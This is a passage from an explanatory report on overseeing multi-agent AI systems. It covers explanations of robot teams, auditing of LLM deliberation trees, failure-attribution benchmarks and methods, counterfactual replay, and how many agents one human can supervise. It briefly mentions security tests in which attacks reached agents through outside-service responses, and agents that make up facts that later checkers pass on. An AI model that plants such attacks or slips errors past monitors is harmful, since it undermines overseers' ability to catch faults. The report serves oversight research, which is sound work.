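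The diagrams are small. With nine robots and seven tasks, they averaged 8 points and about 8 arrows, while a comparison method that drew a separate graph for each robot needed 534 points and 525 arrows. However, the comparison graphs covered 100 runs, and each diagram covers only one. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram as representative, but in this test all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so any diagram would have represented a single run. They note that the diagrams fell into only six types, but they grouped them by number of arrows, and two diagrams with the same number can assign the tasks to different robots.

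The method's answers can also reflect uncertainty accurately but list too many possibilities to be useful. With four warehouse robots and 19 tasks, an answer to a "when" question had 153 possible conditions and no certain ones.

### What people learned from the explanations

Both the 2022 and the 2026 papers tested whether people could use the explanations to answer multiple-choice questions about simulated rescue robots. Each participant tried the new method and a simpler alternative:

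| Explanation | Alternative | Participants | Correct with new method | Correct with alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task chart (2022) | Animation of the same path | 116 | 1.8 of 2 | 0.9 of 2 |
| Filtered answers (2022) | Unfiltered answers | 116 | 5.2 of 6 | 2.3 of 6 |
| Summary with partial order (2026) | Separate graph for each robot | 20 | 4.25 of 6 | 3.1 of 6 |

In the chart test, a typical question was which robots had to work together to remove an obstacle. For the filtered answers, participants read an explanation and predicted what the robots would do on a map. The 2026 summary questions covered who could do a task, who was most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. For each of the three most frequent plans, participants in that test saw a table of who did what and a list of ordering rules, rather than the Hasse diagram itself.

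Another 21 people tested the "must" and "may" answers against answers that listed only certain conditions. They answered two questions of each of three kinds with each method. They did significantly better with the "must" and "may" answers on all three kinds, and took no longer.

People's ratings of the displays were a poor guide to how much they had understood. The 2022 participants got twice as many answers right with the chart as with the animation, but rated the chart significantly higher only for completeness. A company choosing between displays should test how well people understand each one, not just ask which they prefer.

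The researchers recruited all participants through university mailing lists and asked them about what the explanations were designed to convey. A participant could answer every question correctly and still not know that the team sometimes deadlocks.

### Choosing a plan that a person can check

Alternatively, the robots can do something that is easier to explain. Almagor and Lahijanian's *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding* (2020) considers a supervisor who must approve a plan before robots move around a warehouse for hazardous materials. A single picture of all the routes can't show whether the robots will collide, because two routes can cross safely if the robots reach the crossing at different times. A video shows the timing, but the supervisor would need to watch it very slowly to be sure that no robots collide.

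Almagor and Lahijanian divide a plan for several robots into stages so that no two robots use the same place within a stage. The supervisor gets one picture of the robots' paths per stage and only has to check that no paths touch. In one example, a 23-step plan for three robots becomes three pictures, covering steps 1–9, 10–16 and 17–23. Almagor and Lahijanian expect people to find this easy because the brain detects crossing lines very early in visual processing, but they did not test it with supervisors.

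If a plan already exists, a simple procedure can split it into the fewest possible stages. It extends the current stage until a robot is about to enter a place that another robot has used during that stage, then starts a new one. The pictures also show that some delay is safe. Routes within a stage share no places, so a robot that falls behind cannot hit another, as long as every robot finishes the stage before any robot starts the next.

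Finding a plan that needs few stages is much harder. Almagor and Lahijanian prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even for two robots, so no known method is fast in every case. Their search has to store each robot's current position and everywhere it has been during the current stage.

Plans with fewer stages can also take longer to carry out. Suppose five robots must cross a narrow corridor 20 places long. If they follow each other closely, they need about 25 steps but also about 25 stages, because each robot keeps entering the place that the one in front has just left. If each waits until the previous robot is through, they need only five stages but about 100 steps.

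The increase in plan length was usually smaller in Almagor and Lahijanian's tests. In one test with eight robots, going from four stages to three lengthened the plan from 43 steps to 53. With three robots in a building with many small rooms, going from two stages to one lengthened the plan from 46 steps to 76. Some searches ran out of time or memory, so the published results cover only the cases that the program could solve.

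*Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022) made the approach practical for larger groups. Its planner first routes each robot separately, then changes routes one at a time to remove collisions and crossings within a stage. In the version that worked best on large maps, a robot being rerouted must avoid, for the whole of a stage, any place that another robot uses during that stage. With 30 robots on a 33-by-33 grid, this cut the number of stages from about 24 to 6 and took about as long as an ordinary planner. However, the routes became longer, and this version can fail to find a suitable plan when one exists.

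### Finding where a group's reasoning divides

Language models that deliberate have no routes to draw, but they do leave written arguments. Many teams settle on an answer by majority vote, which ignores those arguments and works well only if the agents' mistakes are fairly independent. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, show why. Suppose each of *N* agents is right with probability *p*, and the average correlation between two agents being right is ρ. The share of agents that are right, X̄, then varies from question to question by

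$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)$$

If the correlation ρ between agents' errors is 0.5, averaging the answers of ten agents reduces variance only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones would, and averaging a hundred only as much as about two. Models with similar training often make the same mistake, and a vote counts that mistake once for each agent that makes it.

Yang and colleagues' system, AgentAuditor, arranges the agents' arguments in a tree. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps and compares them by meaning. Agents share a branch while their steps are similar enough, and the tree forks where they differ. At each fork, a judge model receives the steps leading up to it and the next few steps on each branch. It checks the facts, logic, assumptions and adherence to the question's constraints, selects a branch, and moves on to the next fork.

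The judge's input also includes how many agents support each branch, which could bias it toward the majority. Yang and colleagues therefore trained it on pairs of right and wrong branches, balanced so that the more popular branch was not reliably the right one.

In one example, three agents work out how many pizzas to buy for a group of friends. One agent adds cheese and pepperoni slices together, although the two kinds of pizza are cut into different numbers of slices. Another counts the host as an extra eater. The tree separates these errors from the third agent's correct calculation, so an overseer can check two short disagreements without reading three full solutions.

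AgentAuditor was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than voting across four ways of organising the agents and four benchmarks. It helped most when the majority was wrong but another agent was right. On such questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it chose the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 7% for a judge that read the complete arguments. Voting gets all of these questions wrong by definition. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the right answer 97% of the time.

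The models were small, and the gain over voting on GSM8K shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7 points with the strongest of them. Teams of current models would probably gain little on questions this easy.

The tree doesn't help when every agent makes the same mistake, because there is no fork to examine. This was common on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. All three agents gave the same answer to 40% of the questions, and that answer was wrong 62% of the time. For 83% of the questions that voting got wrong, no agent had the right answer.

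An overseer also should not assume that the judge's choice is correct. When it overruled the majority on MuSiQue, its new answer was correct only 26% of the time. Yang and colleagues also changed the order in which the judge saw the branches. Accuracy barely changed, which they take as a sign that the judge responds to content, but about 12% of its decisions did change. This is a serious weakness for an auditor who needs a reason for one particular decision. A fork is still a good place for a person to start reading, and the company can rerun the judge with the branches in a different order to see whether its choice changes.

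### What each explanation leaves out

| | Rare events | Hidden beliefs | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy summary | Omits unusual runs, and the 2022 chart omits all failed ones | Covers what robots detect and do, but not what they expect of each other | Describes observed behaviour, which may have several possible causes |
| Staged route pictures | Show every planned move, but not breakdowns or robots that leave their routes | Don't give a robot's reason for taking a route | Match the plan exactly, but not necessarily what the robots do |
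| Reasoning tree | Can include an argument that only one agent made, but covers only one deliberation | Includes only the beliefs that agents write down | Depends on whether the written reasoning drove the answers |

In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) have high confidence that an explanation is faithful if it comes directly from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of what that part considered. If the explanation comes from a separate model of the system, the developers have to test whether the model matches the system. They can do this by changing the supposed reason in a hypothetical situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

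The policy summaries need this test. The chart shows Rover 2 helping with the rescue, but it would look the same whether Rover 2 goes to the victim because it has detected the victim or because it always follows the drone. The developers could hide the victim from Rover 2's sensors in a simulation and see whether it still goes. Two teams with identical charts may also behave differently in new situations, much as Liu's two networks did despite sharing many rules.

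The route pictures pass more easily because they come from the plan itself, but they cover much less. A supervisor can use them to confirm that no routes conflict without learning whether the robots are going to the right places.

### Should designers build explanations in?

*Explainable Agents (XAg) by Design* (Rodriguez and Thangarajah, 2024) argues that developers should build explanation into an agent's structure from the start. In its design, the agent records what triggered each decision, what information it looked up, how it weighed that information and what it did. People can then query these records. *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey, 2024) gives the example of asking a search-and-rescue drone which places it visited and why. *Requirements-based Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff, 2025) extends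 the approach to link explanations to the requirements the agent was meant to fulfil.

The main advantage of building explanations in is that the reasons come from the decision itself, so nobody has to reconstruct them. Developers can also find faults sooner. But explaining agents afterwards works for teams that somebody else built. Boggess's methods need only observations of the agents' behavior, so a company could apply them to robots it had bought. Building explanations in can also make a system perform worse, as with the longer robot routes and Liu's traceable policy.

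The value of a built-in record depends on how the agent makes decisions. Rodriguez and Thangarajah implemented their design for agents that choose among explicit goals and plans, so the software can record which ones the agent selected and why. A language model has no explicit list of this kind, so the model itself has to fill in any field for how it weighed the information, and that entry may be no more faithful than its other explanations of its own behavior. The software around the model can still log the trigger, the queries and the action. Rodriguez and Thangarajah also say that much work remains on teams that can explain how they cooperate.

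## Tracing an outcome to agents and to the links between them

Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and the step responsible when a team of agents fails, so that the people who run the team know what to repair. Researchers use different rules to decide which step counts as responsible, and these rules can lead to different answers about the same trace.

### Which error counts as the cause?

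Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set the rule that most later work follows. An error is decisive if correcting it, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. Where *C*(τ) is the set of decisive errors in a trace τ, and each error is a pair of an agent *i* and a step *t*, the answer is

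$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\in C(\tau)}t$$

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) instead looks for the first point after which failure was inevitable. If one agent makes up a fact and a later agent is supposed to check facts, the team can still recover until the checker lets the made-up fact through, so the method attributes the failure to the checker. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) also covers failures that no single correction would prevent, by choosing the error whose correction would reduce the failure most.

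In the purchasing example, there were three faults. Finder's licence record was out of date (*F*), Checker skipped the register (*C*), and Buyer's settings let it proceed with a flag open (*B*). The bad order goes out if Finder's record is out of date and at least one of the other two faults is present:

$$\text{bad order}=F\ \text{and}\ (C\ \text{or}\ B)$$

The simplest test is to correct one fault at a time. If Finder had supplied an up-to-date record, the company would not have ordered from this supplier. Correcting only Checker or only Buyer would not have prevented the order, because Buyer would have ignored Checker's flag in the first case and waited for a flag that Checker never raised in the second. This test therefore identifies only Finder, as does the earliest-error rule.

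Under the inevitability rule, the responsible step depends on whether the company treats Buyer's settings as a fixed part of the system. If it does, the order was inevitable as soon as Finder sent its note. If Buyer could have held a flagged order, the team could have recovered until Checker approved the supplier, so Checker's approval is the responsible step.

Correcting Checker and Buyer together would also have averted the order. No test that changes one thing at a time can discover this.

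### Dividing the outcome among several faults

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide an outcome among everything that contributed to it. The company starts with no faults, adds them one at a time and notes which addition makes the bad order go out. It repeats this for every possible sequence:

| Sequence in which the faults are added | Fault that triggers the bad order |
|---|---|
| Finder, Checker, Buyer | Checker |
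| Finder, Buyer, Checker | Buyer |
| Checker, Finder, Buyer | Finder |
| Checker, Buyer, Finder | Finder |
| Buyer, Finder, Checker | Finder |
| Buyer, Checker, Finder | Finder |

Each fault's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the sequences. Finder's is 4/6, or 2/3, and Checker and Buyer have 1/6 each. In general, for *n* faults,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

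Here *N* is the set of all faults, and *v*(*S*) is 1 if the faults in *S* are enough to cause the bad order and 0 otherwise.

Unlike the single-change test, Shapley values give Checker and Buyer some share in the outcome. But a reader who sees 1/6 beside each name might conclude that both faults are minor, even though repairing both would have stopped the order, just as correcting Finder's record would have. The number of combinations to test also doubles with each added fault, from eight for three faults to over a million for 20.

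None of these answers is wrong, because they answer different questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which single correction would have stopped this order? | Correcting Finder's record |
| When did the team lose its last chance to stop the order, if Buyer could have held it? | When Checker approved the supplier |
| How much did each fault contribute, averaged over all sequences? | Finder 2/3, Checker 1/6, Buyer 1/6 |
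| What should the company repair so that another expired licence cannot lead to an order? | Checker and Buyer together |

The last question is probably the most useful to the company, because Finder will come across other expired licences and correcting one record prevents only one bad order. An overseer should write down the question before choosing a rule. Otherwise, a report that names Finder may lead the company to fix the wrong thing.

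### Who&When: the starting point in 2025

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The researchers then tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find that agent and step: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found an error, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the error.

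The best accuracy for naming the agent was 53.5%, from reading the whole log at once. For naming the exact step, it was 14.2%, from reading one step at a time, while choosing a step at random would have averaged about 11.6%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell almost to zero for all three methods.

Naming the agent is easier than naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

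The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. All three correctly identified which agent made the most decisive errors in the collection's only hand-built system. A company could use such a result to decide which agent to improve first, even if the method could not explain a particular order.

### How far experts agree

The three experts who annotated Who&When spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on it, or about 27 minutes per run. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels, and they settled these by discussion.

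Chen and colleagues measured agreement among their three annotators before any discussion, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) reports a study in which three experts could mark any number of steps in each of 289 failed runs. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases about which steps had caused the failure. They sometimes had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For instance, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code.

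In and colleagues conclude that a failure can have several valid attributions, and that language models scored badly on Who&When because it accepts only one. That probably explains some of the low scores but not all of them. Experts who can mark any number of steps may disagree just because some are stricter than others, and Chen's annotators agreed fairly well when they all applied one rule. Where experts do disagree about a serious failure, the overseer should report each attribution with its reasons.

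### What full traces add

The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not the full instructions and context each one received. Chen and colleagues judged that developers using such logs could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures. In the purchasing example, an overseer who had only the agents' outputs could not tell whether Checker's instructions mentioned the register.

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues released TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures with complete inputs and outputs and a working copy of each system. They compared how well a language-model agent could attribute the failures with different amounts of information:

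| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full traces | 66% | 30% |
| Full traces and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

The reported 76% improvement in step accuracy from full traces is relative. The absolute gain is 13 percentage points, which is still much larger than the gain from reruns. However, the method had access to the task's correct answer in these tests. Without it, step accuracy was 26% with full traces and 28% with reruns.

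Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, one of the three systems, where a lead agent directs several specialists. The method found the right step in 52% of cases when the error came in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it came in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan often has no visible effect until a later step fails.

### DCFA and the best current scores

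DCFA, from September 2026, aims to distinguish the decisive error from minor mistakes and later symptoms. A language model works through a trace as follows:

1. It lists steps that look wrong.
2. It links an earlier step to a later one if it judges the earlier step both necessary for the later one and enough to bring it about.
3. It uses these links to propose a decisive error.
4. It follows the links backwards and forwards from that error, estimating how far a correction at each neighbouring step would bring the final answer closer to the right one.
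5. It chooses the decisive error from this short list.

Averaged over six models, DCFA found the right step in 44.8% of the Who&When runs from automatically generated teams and 20.7% of those from the hand-built system, whose runs were much longer. Its overall accuracy was about 37%. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, reran DCFA with two other models and got 36.4% and 37.5%, so the result seems reliable. However, DCFA only has the model predict what would have happened under its corrections, without carrying them out.

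*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores on the full Who&When set, at 72.3% for identifying the agent and 52.7% for the step. The method also maps how steps depend on each other, then traces how each suspected error spread. With only 184 runs, the margin of error on the step score is about ±7 percentage points, so DeFA's lead over the next-best methods is uncertain.

Its answer was within three steps of the right one in 71.7% of runs, but that margin is wide for many of the logs. About two thirds of them come from automatically generated teams, and these average only 8.7 steps, so a window of three steps on either side can cover most of a log.

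Scores vary much more between test sets than between the leading methods. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program to rank steps by their wording, and it did extremely well on errors that researchers had planted:

| Test set | Method | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, 6,257 runs with planted errors | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |
| Who&When, 184 natural failures | Deng and colleagues | 52.7% |
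| TraceElephant, 218 natural failures | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |
| LongRCA, 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps | Luo and colleagues | 23.6% |

A planted error has one known origin, may stand out from the surrounding text, and can leave a clue in the log. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, found that in 636 of 811 planted-error runs from Magentic-One, the planted step was the only step that differed from the system's own copy of its instructions. They removed the copy before testing, but a method that kept it could find the error without diagnosing anything. A company should therefore judge an attribution tool by its results on natural failures, preferably the company's own.

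Even the best-scoring method on Who&When names the wrong step almost half the time. An overseer can use its answer to decide where to start reading but should not accept it as a finding.

### Looking for the fault in a handoff

These methods return an agent and a step, but the fault may lie in how one agent used another's work. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a program correctly calculated that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. Another agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the team of agents repeated the mistake in its final answer. A diagram of which agent used which output would look the same whether the error was made by the program or by the agent that read its result.

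Their method, BLADE, first estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on and selects up to two of them. A model then judges whether the decision used each source properly, introduced a new error, passed on an old one or repaired it. Accepting an unverified claim counts as introducing an error, so Checker introduced one when it relied on Finder's note, even though the note was also misleading. Finally, the model rereads the whole trace with these judgements and can overrule them.

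Knowing which steps were linked did not consistently improve attribution. Adding the judgements about how agents used their sources raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four test sets where Guo and colleagues made this comparison. BLADE found the right step in about 46.7% of the Who&When runs without knowing the correct answers to the tasks. Luo and colleagues' best result was the same, but their method used the correct answers. This difference matters because an overseer often does not know the right answer.

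The judgements about individual handoffs are much weaker evidence on natural failures than on planted ones. In the planted-error runs from Magentic-One, a decision that BLADE marked as introducing an error was the decisive one 59.5% of the time. On the natural failures in Who&When, this was true of 11.9% of marked decisions, compared with 5.2% of unmarked ones. A marked handoff is worth checking, but in a natural failure it is usually not the decisive step.

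### Sorting failures into kinds

A taxonomy sorts failures by kind instead of tracing each to a step. The best-known one for multi-agent systems is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Its 14 kinds of failure cover poor system design, bad coordination between agents and inadequate checking. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), coordination breakdowns and design faults did as much harm as individual models' errors in the more than 1,600 traces analyzed for MAST. A company that looked only for the agent with the weakest model could miss these problems.

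A label in a taxonomy does not establish what caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) note in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that MAST's developers often found inadequate checking in successful runs too. If Finder's record had been up to date, Checker could have skipped the register without causing harm. To find out whether skipped checks matter, the company has to compare how often they occur in good and bad orders, and then test what happens when Checker does consult the register.

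Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show how counts can mislead. In a set of security tests, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through a response from an outside service. This high share does not show that the route is especially dangerous, because 84.6% of all the tests used it. After adjusting for the type of attack, they could not tell whether the route affected an attack's chance of success.

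*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that companies derive categories from their own traces and keep people involved in attribution. For the purchasing company, "approved without a register query" would be a more useful category than "inadequate checking", because software can count it and the company knows what to fix.

### Effects that pass through other agents

An action can affect the outcome by changing what other agents do or by changing the world directly. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these two effects. In a simulated hospital, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician had followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. The paper estimates that the treatment would have had an 82%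 chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI and given drugs to raise blood pressure.

To divide up this effect, they consider a mixed case. The clinician takes the original action at step 10, but afterwards both the clinician and the AI act as they would have done if the clinician had overridden the AI. Let *Y* be the actual outcome, *Y*<sub>alt</sub> the outcome after the alternative action and *Y*<sub>mix</sub> the outcome in the mixed case. Then

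$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{alt}}]-Y}_{\text{total effect}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{mix}}]-Y}_{\text{through the agents}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{alt}}]-\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{mix}}]}_{\text{through the patient's state}}$$

With failure counted as 0 and success as 1, the total effect is 0.82. Of this, 0.374 (about 46%) comes from how the clinician and the AI would have reacted later, and 0.446 (about 54%) comes from the change in the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues then use Shapley values to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI. They divide the second part among the patient's states at different times, according to how much each state helps predict the effect.

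In the purchasing example, Finder could have avoided the failure in two ways. If it had proposed a licensed supplier, the order would have been lawful even if Checker and Buyer had behaved as before. If it had instead added a warning to its note, the effect would have depended entirely on how Checker and Buyer reacted. The company can rely on the first kind of repair without trusting the other agents to respond well.

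The calculation needs a causal model of the agents and their surroundings. Records alone are not enough to identify the right model, because different models can fit the same observations but imply different answers about what would have happened otherwise. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume that the random influences on different agents and states are independent, and restrict how chance can affect outcomes. They tested the method in simulations, where they controlled the environment.

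A company that runs language-model agents will rarely have such a model, but it can approximate the mixed case in a test environment. It would record what Checker and Buyer do after receiving a corrected note, then rerun the test with the original note and make them repeat those actions.

### Why one replay is not enough

Counterfactual replay means rerunning a recorded episode with one element changed, as in the test of Finder's note. A single replay can easily mislead because agents behave partly at random.

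Suppose the original purchase would end in a bad order in 90% of reruns. If the company changes a step that has no influence and reruns the purchase once, there is a 10% chance that no bad order follows and the step appears decisive. If it tests ten such steps once each, the chance that at least one appears decisive is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

The remedy, as with reworded messages, is to repeat the runs of every version. These numbers are invented:

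| Version | Bad orders in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 45 |
| Finder's record corrected | 0 |
| Only Checker corrected | 44 |
| Only Buyer corrected | 46 |
| Checker and Buyer corrected | 1 |

Fifty runs are plenty when the differences are this large, but the company would need about 200 runs of each version to reliably distinguish a 90% failure rate from an 80% one.

In their rerun tests, Chen and colleagues changed the input to a suspected step and watched only the next three steps, because randomness in later steps made longer runs hard to interpret. This shows whether the agents' behaviour improves over those three steps, but not whether the task would have succeeded.

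Restoring the original situation is difficult too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested saved snapshots of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program in place of a language model so that the agent added no randomness. They restored each of 24 snapshots five times with the same random seed, and the five copies always matched each other. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

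The snapshots had not recorded the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved and restored that position too, all 24 restored runs matched the original. An overseer should therefore compare restored runs with the original, since agreement among the copies is weak evidence that they are accurate. The comparison should include individual steps, because the final results in this experiment were always the same and would not have revealed the problem.

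Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several published methods that rerun agents from a recorded point, but no reported measurements of how well the restored runs match the original. An exact match may be impossible when another company hosts the model. In that case, the overseer can rerun the agents repeatedly without changing anything and check whether they fail about as often as the live system does.

The world may also have changed since the failure, sometimes because of the error itself. Suppose Finder had emailed the unlicensed supplier and received a quote. If the company deletes the email from Finder's history but leaves the quote in the inbox, it creates a situation that could never have happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that changing only an agent's history measures the effect of what the agent saw. To measure the error's full effect, the company must restart from before the error, or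 change the history and the surroundings together.

### Causal contribution and responsibility

Finder's Shapley value of 2/3 does not mean that Finder or its developer deserves two thirds of the blame. Finder's job was to look for suppliers, and it may have done that as instructed. Checker was supposed to confirm the licence and did not, although doing so would not have stopped this order. The calculation leaves out whoever configured Buyer to ignore flags, because the company listed only the agents' faults. If the company also counted the supplier's decision to leave an expired licence online, the shares would change even though nobody had acted differently.

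Moral and legal responsibility also depend on what people had a duty to do, what they could have foreseen and what they had the power to change. Causal analysis can contribute facts, such as whether a flag would have stopped the order, but overseers have to find the duties in the agents' instructions, the company's allocation of work, its contracts and the law. Chen and colleagues' rule combines causes and duties, because it excuses an early mistake only if a later agent had the job of catching it. An overseer who uses that rule should state where the job was assigned.

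Wang and colleagues describe DCFA as a diagnostic aid and warn against using it to automatically judge agents or hold them accountable. The same caution applies to methods with higher scores. If a tool picks the wrong step almost half the time, its answer is not enough to discipline an employee or hold a supplier liable.

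## Showing the evidence to people and testing whether they catch errors

Even the best attribution tools often identify the wrong step, so a person still has to check the evidence. That person has limited time and can miss a fault even when it is on the screen. Before relying on human overseers, a company needs to know how many agents one person can supervise, what to display, and how many faults that person will catch.

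### How many agents can one person supervise?

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that word for the number of robots one person can operate at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, estimate it from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to put it right:

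$$FO=\frac{NT}{IT}+1$$

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and each check takes 4 minutes, the overseer can check five other agents in the meantime. The fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6.

This is an upper limit, because an overseer with six such agents would have no free time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the overseer could manage only four of these agents.

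Cummings and Mitchell also add waiting time (WT). An agent may have to wait because the overseer is busy with another one or has not noticed the problem:

$$FO=\frac{NT}{IT+WT}+1$$

With an average wait of 4 minutes, the result is 20/8 + 1 = 3.5, so the overseer can manage three agents. In simulations of people supervising unmanned aircraft, accounting for waiting time reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the delay occurred because operators did not realise that an aircraft needed attention. Predicted capacity fell by 36% even in a highly automated system that needed people only for exceptions.

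The basic formula assumes identical robots that perform independently, whereas Finder, Checker and Buyer depend on one another. To check one of Buyer's orders, the overseer may also have to read Finder's note and Checker's approval. If that lengthens the check from 4 minutes to 10, fan-out falls from six to three even without any waiting. One misleading note can also create problems for all three agents at once, so the overseer faces a queue.

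Fan-out is also a poor guide for irreversible actions. A robot that drifts off course can often wait a few minutes for help, but Buyer can place an unlawful order in seconds. The company should make Buyer wait for a person's approval before taking such actions, and count approval time as part of the overseer's work.

### When more detail helps

In 2014 Jessie Chen, of the US Army Research Laboratory, and others proposed a model of what an agent's display should contain. It has three levels, which the purchasing company might apply to Checker like this:

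| Level | What the display contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goal and current action | Checker is about to approve this supplier |
| 2 | The reasons for it | Checker has Finder's note but no reply from the register |
| 3 | The expected result and its uncertainty | Buyer will order in ten minutes, and the licence may have lapsed |

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested three levels of detail with people directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions at each level of detail, and the recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight. People performed better with more detail, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

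*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a larger test, in which 131 students each completed 200 missions. They had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles, and the software's advice was right 75% of the time. With the more detailed display, which included the software's calculations and the expected effects of things like rain, students decided more accurately and quickly and reported less workload. Labelling the advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident made no overall difference. Students rejected more of the wrong advice when it was labelled "somewhat" confident, but they also rejected more of the right advice.

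An overseer's main job is to catch bad decisions, and someone can fail at it while still having high overall accuracy. Someone who accepted every recommendation in the students' task would be right 75% of the time and catch no errors. The same paper reviews two earlier experiments in which extra detail helped people accept good advice more than it helped them reject bad advice. In a third, people given more detail rejected less of the bad advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), more detail did not improve accuracy, and people checked the automation less often. That paper counts the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time, but it could be a serious problem when overseeing agents that make confident mistakes.

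The kind of detail people see also affects whether they catch errors. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles. An agent suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. One group saw only the suggestions, the second also saw the reason for each, and the third saw the reason and how many hours old the information was. Giving reasons made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions. Adding the age of the information undid some of that benefit, apparently because people could not tell what it implied. In a second experiment, where people could also see possible dangers on the suggested route, the agent's reasons made little difference.

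The purchasing company could make the same mistake by displaying "licence copy retrieved four hours ago", which doesn't tell the overseer whether four hours matters. "The licence expired in March" would be more useful in the same space.

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* compared decisions made within 25 seconds with those made within 12 seconds. People were less accurate and reported more workload under the shorter limit, and a more detailed display did not remove that disadvantage.

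Reviewers of this research disagree about its overall result. The 2024 paper cites reviews that associate more detail with more accurate decisions, without added time or workload. Rajabiyazdi, who combined ten studies statistically, could not conclude that more detail improves performance on average. As with the charts of robot teams, people's ratings of a display are a poor guide to how well they perform with it. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), operators found a display that included uncertainty less usable but performed better with it. A company therefore has to test its own display, also because these experiments mostly concerned advice from one agent, and the faults in a team often lie between agents.

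With a swarm of robots, the designer also has to choose between showing each robot and showing the group. Suppose 200 robots are choosing between two sites. On a screen with 200 moving dots, an operator may struggle to see which site is ahead. A summary such as "site A 120, site B 70, undecided 10" makes the leader obvious, but it would look the same whether the ten undecided robots were still exploring or stuck behind a wall. It makes sense to show the group first and let the operator inspect individual robots that don't fit the pattern. For the purchasing agents, the group view could be a timeline of each order's handoffs, with links to the full traces.

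### What overseers read, skip and infer

Unlike participants in display experiments, who have to look at the display, people at work can choose what to read. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used software agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

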